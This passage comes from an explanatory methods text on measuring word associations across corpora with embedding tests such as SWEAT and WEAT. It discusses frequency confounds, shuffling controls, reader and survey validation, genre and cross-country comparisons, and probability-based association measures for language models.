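| Shuffling texts between the corpora | Chance variation between texts and training runs | Any systematic difference, including frequency |

The simplest remedy is to match the pole lists by frequency. Valentini and colleagues recommend attribute lists with similar average frequencies, so that frequency does not systematically favour one pole. They add that balancing every word at once is difficult when the lists are long. The Zipf filter in the SWEAT procedure does not match the lists, since it sets only a minimum frequency. For SWEAT, it would also help to choose pole words that are about equally common in the two corpora.

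Downsampling deletes random sentences from one corpus until a word is as frequent there as in the other. This discards evidence, and vectors learned from fewer occurrences are less precise. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) presents GloVe-V, a method that keeps rare words without treating their vectors as exact. It estimates the uncertainty of each word's position and uses these estimates to compute an interval around the association score. The interval accounts for the imprecision of rare words' vectors, but not for a systematic shift toward one pole.

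Shuffling the words within each corpus, as in the Wikipedia experiment, provides a baseline for the effect of frequency. One computes SWEAT on vectors from the two shuffled corpora and compares the result with the real score. If the real score is no larger, frequency is enough to explain it. Subtracting the baseline from the real score would be riskier, because the baseline may exaggerate the error in that score. Vectors from shuffled text have almost nothing to represent except frequency, and Valentini and colleagues found that words separate by frequency more sharply there than in normal text.

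Shuffling texts between the corpora can also show whether an apparent effect comes from the method. Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, used it to test a proposed law that frequent words change their meaning more slowly. They redistributed short passages of English fiction at random among the decades of the twentieth century, which removed any real change in meaning between decades. The correlation between a word's frequency and its measured change was −0.747 in the shuffled decades and −0.748 in the real ones, so the supposed law was largely a product of the method. *Word Embeddings* (2020) argues that averaging over repeated training runs separates real from shuffled decades more clearly, which suggests that training noise had hidden part of the real effect.

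This control exposed a frequency effect because the law concerned differences between words within the same corpora. SWEAT instead compares the same words across corpora, and shuffling the texts gives each word about the same frequency in both. An error caused by unequal frequencies then disappears from the control but remains in the real comparison, where it looks like a genuine difference. *Time-Out* (2019) states the general principle that a control condition must resemble the original in everything except the variable of interest.

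Schlechtweg and colleagues used a version that comes closer to this standard. For each target word, they pooled the sentences containing it from both corpora, shuffled them, and divided them again so that the word kept roughly its original frequency in each corpus. They did this for two comparisons, one between German texts from two periods and one between general and cooking texts. The table shows the rank correlation between the measured differences in meaning and human judgments, which should be close to zero if the shuffling worked.

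| Comparison | Original texts | Sentences shuffled | Shuffled and downsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two periods | 0.816 | 0.180 | 0.372 |
| General and cooking texts | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.576 |

Shuffling removed most of the correlation for the two periods but almost none for the cooking texts, even though the words' senses were now mixed in both corpora. Schlechtweg and colleagues suspected frequency, because how much a word's meaning differed was correlated with how often it occurs in the small cooking corpus. They reduced every target word to about 50 occurrences in each corpus, but the correlation fell only to 0.576, so equal frequencies and shuffled sentences were not enough to produce a clean control. They suggest that small differences in meaning survived the shuffle and that the method may register more change for words with several senses, but they did not establish the cause.

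A researcher who wants to reduce differences in subject matter has to change the selection of texts. For example, they can compare two newspapers using only articles about the same events from the same weeks, or two forums using only threads about the same question. This makes the corpora smaller and the vectors noisier, and the comparison no longer reflects differences in what each community chooses to write about.

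## What a difference between corpora says about the people who wrote them

A SWEAT difference that remains after every check for word frequency, general tone and word senses is still a difference between two collections of text, but most researchers want to know about people. A researcher comparing Childfree with BabyBumps on the parenting words could make three kinds of claim, and each needs its own evidence.

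| Claim | Example | Evidence needed beyond a significant SWEAT |
|---|---|---|
| About the texts | "Words for children are closer to negative words on Childfree." | Control sets and resampled texts |
| About readers | "People who read both forums would find children portrayed more negatively on Childfree." | Ratings by readers who do not know the source |
| About the writers | "Members of Childfree like children less." | A separate measure of members' attitudes, and evidence that the posts represent the members |

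Bianchi and colleagues infer writers' attitudes directly from their texts. They write that when the attribute sets are two poles, a high difference "reveals different attitudes". Their Reddit experiment cannot test this inference, because they compared only communities they already expected to disagree, and a difference in subject matter can produce a large score even between communities with the same attitudes.

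### Do readers notice the associations?

An embedding can link two words that never occur together, and nobody reads a whole corpus, so it is not obvious that readers perceive what the vectors measure. Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*. They started from an earlier study of 697,913 German news articles, which had measured how close the names of ethnic and religious groups are to words for admiration and fear. For the experiment they chose Italians, whom the articles portrayed in a balanced way. It had three steps:

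1. They collected pairs of sentences that connect Italians to an emotion only through another word. One sentence might mention an Italian actor, for example, and the other an actor's admirable performance. For fear, one of the connecting words was *escalation*. They also collected control pairs without such connections, which gave 347 pairs for each condition before editing.
2. They deleted all other mentions of Italians from the news corpus, inserted one set of sentences, and trained GloVe vectors 100 times. They repeated this for each set. The median single-category score for *Italiener* ("Italian") leaned toward admiration with the admiration sentences and toward fear with the fear sentences. The control sentences gave a value in between.
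3. They had 1,937 members of a German-language survey panel read 50 sentences from one of the sets. The participants then rated how positively the sentences portrayed Italians, and how much admiration and fear they expressed.

The choice of sentences explained 20% of the variance in perceived positivity, 21% in perceived admiration and 16% in perceived fear, well above the 2% the experiment was designed to detect. Readers' ratings for the control sentences were closer to those for the admiration sentences than to those for the fear sentences, which matches the pattern in the vectors.

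Contrary to one prediction, readers of the admiration sentences did not perceive less fear than readers of the control sentences. This matters for any test with two poles, because an association score rises by the same amount whether a word moves toward A or away from B, but readers may not treat the two movements as equivalent. A study that makes a claim about readers should therefore report the mean cosine with each pole as well as the difference between them.

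The experiment is good evidence that texts with a more favourable score also read as more favourable, but weaker evidence that readers pick up indirect connections. In one of the fear examples, an Italian politician blames the government for an escalation, which sounds unpleasant even without a second sentence about fear. The material was also far more concentrated than a normal corpus, since half the sentences mentioned Italians and the researchers had selected them for their connections. Müller and colleagues point out that they tested only three levels of association, so their results do not show how large a difference in scores must be before people notice it. They also ask whose perceptions should count. Of their participants, 83.5% had the highest German school-leaving certificate, and Italian immigrants might read the same sentences differently.

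A simpler version would suit SWEAT. A researcher could draw random sentences containing the target words from both corpora, hide their source, and ask people how favourably each sentence portrays the topic. If the ratings did not differ between the corpora, the claim about readers would have no support, though the claim about the texts could still be true.

### How closely embeddings match surveys

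The obvious standard for claims about writers is what people say or do when researchers ask them directly. In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) surveyed 247 online workers about 57 identities, such as *judge*, *nurse*, *toddler* and *thug*. Respondents rated each identity on 17 scales, including bad to good, weak to strong and male to female. Joseph and Morgan compared the average answers, and those from three older datasets, with scores from 12 public embeddings.

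The average correlation was 0.32 across all the embeddings, word lists and formulas tested. It depended most on the subject. Beliefs about gender and about links to medicine or the family matched well, while beliefs about age and most racial categories matched poorly. The match was better on scales where the survey answers put the identities further apart (r = 0.91), which explains much of the difference between subjects.

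With the best method for each scale, the embeddings agreed with the survey on 74.9% of the clear comparisons between identities, compared with about 50% for guessing. That figure is somewhat inflated because Joseph and Morgan used the same survey to choose the best method. Agreement was almost perfect for the most extreme beliefs and inconsistent for moderate ones. For example, on the scale for how many people with an identity are Black, the vectors ranked *thug* and *criminal* perfectly but not *liberal*. If the same is true of differences between communities, SWEAT will match surveys best where the communities already obviously disagree.

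Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, covered more topics and used the IAT, the test on which the WEAT is modelled. Their data were about 200,000 responses from Project Implicit, which runs IATs online, on 95 pairs of concepts, such as dogs and cats or astrology and science. They predicted the average IAT result for each pair from word2vec vectors trained on news. The WEAT's difference in mean scores, not divided by a standard deviation, explained 13% of the variation in average results between pairs.

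Bhatia and Walasek doubled this figure, to 26% of the variation, with the same vectors. They took 13,915 words that people had rated from unpleasant to pleasant, fitted a regression that predicts a word's rating from its vector, and applied it to the concepts in the IATs. Using all the rated words as two large poles explained 20%, while using only the ten most pleasant and ten most unpleasant words performed poorly. The regression still rated Pepsi above Coke, unlike the participants, probably because *coke* is also the name of a drug and a fuel.

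The regression was much worse at predicting what participants said about their own attitudes. It significantly predicted only three of 11 questionnaire measures. The best predicted measure was participants' beliefs about how their culture regards the two concepts, and the regression explained only 13% of the variance in it. People can know that a culture values one thing over another without agreeing. This evidence therefore better supports the claim that the writers' culture associates the topic with unpleasant things than the claim that the writers dislike the topic.

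Both studies compare many topics within one body of text, whereas SWEAT compares one topic between two bodies of text. An embedding could correctly rate puppies as more pleasant than prisons and still fail to show whether cat owners like puppies less than dog owners do. The study of US metropolitan areas compared populations, but the links between the WEAT and local attitudes were no longer statistically significant once the regression included how often people tweeted the names. A proper test of SWEAT would need surveys of perhaps 50 communities on one topic, an embedding for each community, and a check of whether larger SWEAT differences go with larger differences in the survey answers.

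### Who is speaking in a corpus

Even a perfect measure of the attitudes in a corpus would weight each author by how much they wrote. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, and 50 of them who dislike children write 40% of the posts. If those 50 had an average association score of −0.10 and everyone else averaged 0.02, the mean over members would be 0.014, but the mean weighted by posts would be −0.028. Although an embedding does not average authors exactly like this, the corpus can still lean negative while 95% of the members lean positive. Resampling authors shows how much a result depends on the most active ones, but it cannot account for members who only read.

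The word "writers" can also cover several groups. A reporter writes an article in *Il Giornale*, an editor revises it, and much of the text may be statements by politicians. None of these people are the newspaper's readers, so a SWEAT difference between two newspapers does not measure a difference between left-wing and right-wing voters.

Word embeddings also don't capture who holds the opinion in a sentence. If a pregnant woman complains that a colleague called her baby disgusting, her post moves *baby* toward *disgusting*, just as the colleague's own post would. "Children are not a burden" puts *children* near *burden*. A tired parent's sarcastic "what a joy" about a baby that screamed all night moves *baby* toward *joy*. These errors cancel in SWEAT if they are equally common in both corpora, but the score will be misleading if one forum quotes its critics or uses sarcasm more often than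 the other. Deleting marked quotations removes some of the problem. To check for the remaining errors, a researcher can read a sample of the sentences in which target and pole words occur together and record whose opinion each one expresses.

### The same subject in different genres

Genre can change the associations even when the subject stays the same. Chen and colleagues analyzed English songs by training separate word2vec vectors for genres and for topics within them. An algorithm had grouped the songs into topics, and the typical words of one topic are *tears*, *heart* and *wish*. Within that topic, words for physical appearance lean toward male words in R&B and toward female words in pop. In country, all the target sets lean female, including words for intelligence and strength.

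These scores have no significance tests, so some of the contrasts may be noise. They also cannot show that R&B and pop artists think differently about appearance. Singers perform characters, often in words someone else wrote, and Chen and colleagues name sarcasm as a difficulty. A genre's overall score can also depend heavily on one theme. The most common topic in rap accounts for 38% of the rap songs, while the most common topic in pop accounts for less than 2% of the pop songs.

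Machine-written text shows the effect of style more clearly, because no human community wrote it. Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaKritika*, used language models to generate text in ten Indian languages as training material for other models. They trained fastText vectors on the Hindi text in each style and ran the WEAT. For gender stereotypes, the effect size was highest in stories (1.58), followed by imitation Reddit posts (1.21). For stereotypes about Hindus and Muslims, it was 1.73 in how-to guides and 1.30 in textbook passages. The source documents may also have differed between styles, so style is not the only possible cause. Still, a researcher who found such gaps between two human corpora might well attribute them to the writers' beliefs.

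A difference between one group's private messages and another group's press releases is very weak evidence about either group's attitudes. The safest comparison therefore keeps the genre constant, for instance by comparing news reports with news reports.

### Comparing countries through their languages

Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, compared populations on a much larger scale, using ready-made fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia in 82 languages and on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, in 75. Napp measured how much more strongly male words are associated than female words with career over family, mathematics over the liberal arts, and science over the arts. The word lists were machine-translated for languages other than English.

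Napp assigned each corpus to the country whose residents contribute most to that language's Wikipedia. Across 63 corpora, the combined stereotype score correlated at 0.67 with an index of individualism and at 0.54 with national income. The pattern held under other ways of matching languages to countries, including a restriction to languages where one country contributes more than half.

The single-category test measures female and male words separately, which the WEAT cannot do. In Wikipedia, female words lean more toward family and away from career in more individualistic countries, while male words show no significant relationship with individualism. The stronger stereotype in those countries comes mainly from how the texts use words for women.

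Napp interprets the results as evidence that gender stereotypes are stronger in richer and more individualistic countries, and offers several explanations, such as a greater tendency in those countries to think that men's and women's choices express their true preferences. The study only correlates countries' characteristics, so its results cannot show which of these explanations are correct. They also cannot separate men's beliefs from women's.

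Explanations that do not involve stronger beliefs are also possible. Napp notes that people in Western countries may discuss gender stereotypes more openly. An article that criticises the expectation that women stay at home still puts *women* near *home*, so a country with more such criticism could appear more stereotyped. Internet use, translation and grammar also vary between countries. The choice of text also affects the results. The combined scores from Wikipedia and Common Crawl correlate at only 0.59, although both are meant to represent the same languages.

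With this many languages, errors unrelated to income or individualism mostly weaken the correlations, but they are more serious when comparing two countries. Napp, for example, contrasts the United States, which has a career and family score of 0.042, with Bangladesh, which has a score of −0.003. The American score comes from English web pages written by people all over the world, and the two sets of target words are translations of each other. SWEAT requires the same words in both corpora, so it is better suited to comparing corpora such as British and American newspapers.

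### One score for the whole web

Other studies apply the single-category test to general web text and treat the result as a measure of public opinion. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested terms such as *artificial intelligence* and *robot* in five English embeddings, three made with GloVe and two with fastText. The terms were associated with high competence and, less strongly, with high warmth. They were also closer to words for men, young people, rich people and white people than to words for women, old people, poor people and non-white people.

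Wang and colleagues then repeated the analysis with 30 BERT-type language models, which predict a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The competence result replicated, but the warmth result reversed. Averaged over both methods, the effect for warmth was not significant (d = −0.03). Agreement among five embeddings is therefore weaker evidence than five independent confirmations, because the embeddings share a method and its weaknesses.

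The study also tested people directly, which few other studies do. In single-category IATs and questionnaires, 99 participants associated AI with both high competence and high warmth. But these participants were native Chinese speakers, and all the texts were in English. The agreement between participants and texts suggests that the association is widespread. It does not show that the embeddings measure what English-speaking writers think, and it cannot explain why the two text methods disagree on warmth.

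Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether rich or poor people more strongly believe that AI belongs with the rich. SWEAT could at least show whether texts by the two groups differ in how strongly they associate AI with the rich, if each group had its own corpus.

### Present uses

Researchers now use these tests mainly to describe text. That is why Chen and colleagues chose word2vec over a newer model such as BERT. Vectors trained from scratch on the lyrics reflect only the lyrics, while a pretrained model also includes associations from its earlier training text.

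The text can also be machine-generated. Manoj and colleagues used the WEAT to check their synthetic data before training a model on it. For religious stereotypes in Hindi, the effect size was 1.43 in the source web pages and 1.14 in the textbook-style text generated from them. They also replaced about 20 stereotyped passages per target word with passages that reversed the stereotype, which lowered the effect size from 1.34 to 1.29. They conclude that generation and targeted replacement both reduce bias.

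These comparisons are uncertain. The study gives three different effect sizes for generated Hindi textbook text (1.30, 1.34 and 1.14), presumably from different samples, so a drop of 0.05 could easily be chance. Running SWEAT on the web pages and the generated text, once with the words for Muslims and once with the words for Hindus, would show which group's associations had changed.

Associations inside current language models call for other methods, because these models have no single fixed vector per word. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, use the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. They insert a target word t into a neutral prompt about associated words and record the model's raw score z(v, t) for each attribute word v as the continuation. They then convert the scores into shares that add up to 1:

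p(v, t) = exp(z(v, t)) / sum of exp(z(u, t)) over all attribute words u

The mean share of the words in A minus the mean share of the words in B replaces the association score, and the rest follows the WEAT. With 25 words in each pole, this difference cannot exceed 0.04, so it can't be compared in size with a difference in cosines.

Hodel and colleagues tried RPAM on GPT-2 and two versions of Mistral-7B, all much smaller than today's leading models. It reproduced the direction of all ten original WEATs in each model. For 399 words, its pleasantness scores correlated with human ratings at 0.67 to 0.71. They also prompted one of the Mistral models to rate the same words in writing. Its answers correlated with the RPAM scores at 0.73 and with the human ratings at 0.89, so RPAM captures only part of what the model expresses when prompted directly.

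RPAM needs access to a model's probabilities, which some companies do not release, and Hodel and colleagues have tested it only in English. When a company releases less, researchers can work with the model's output. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o complete sentences about which occupations AI would benefit and which it would replace, and used the 20 most likely next words that OpenAI's interface returned. The model associated more prestigious occupations more strongly with benefits (r = 0.71).
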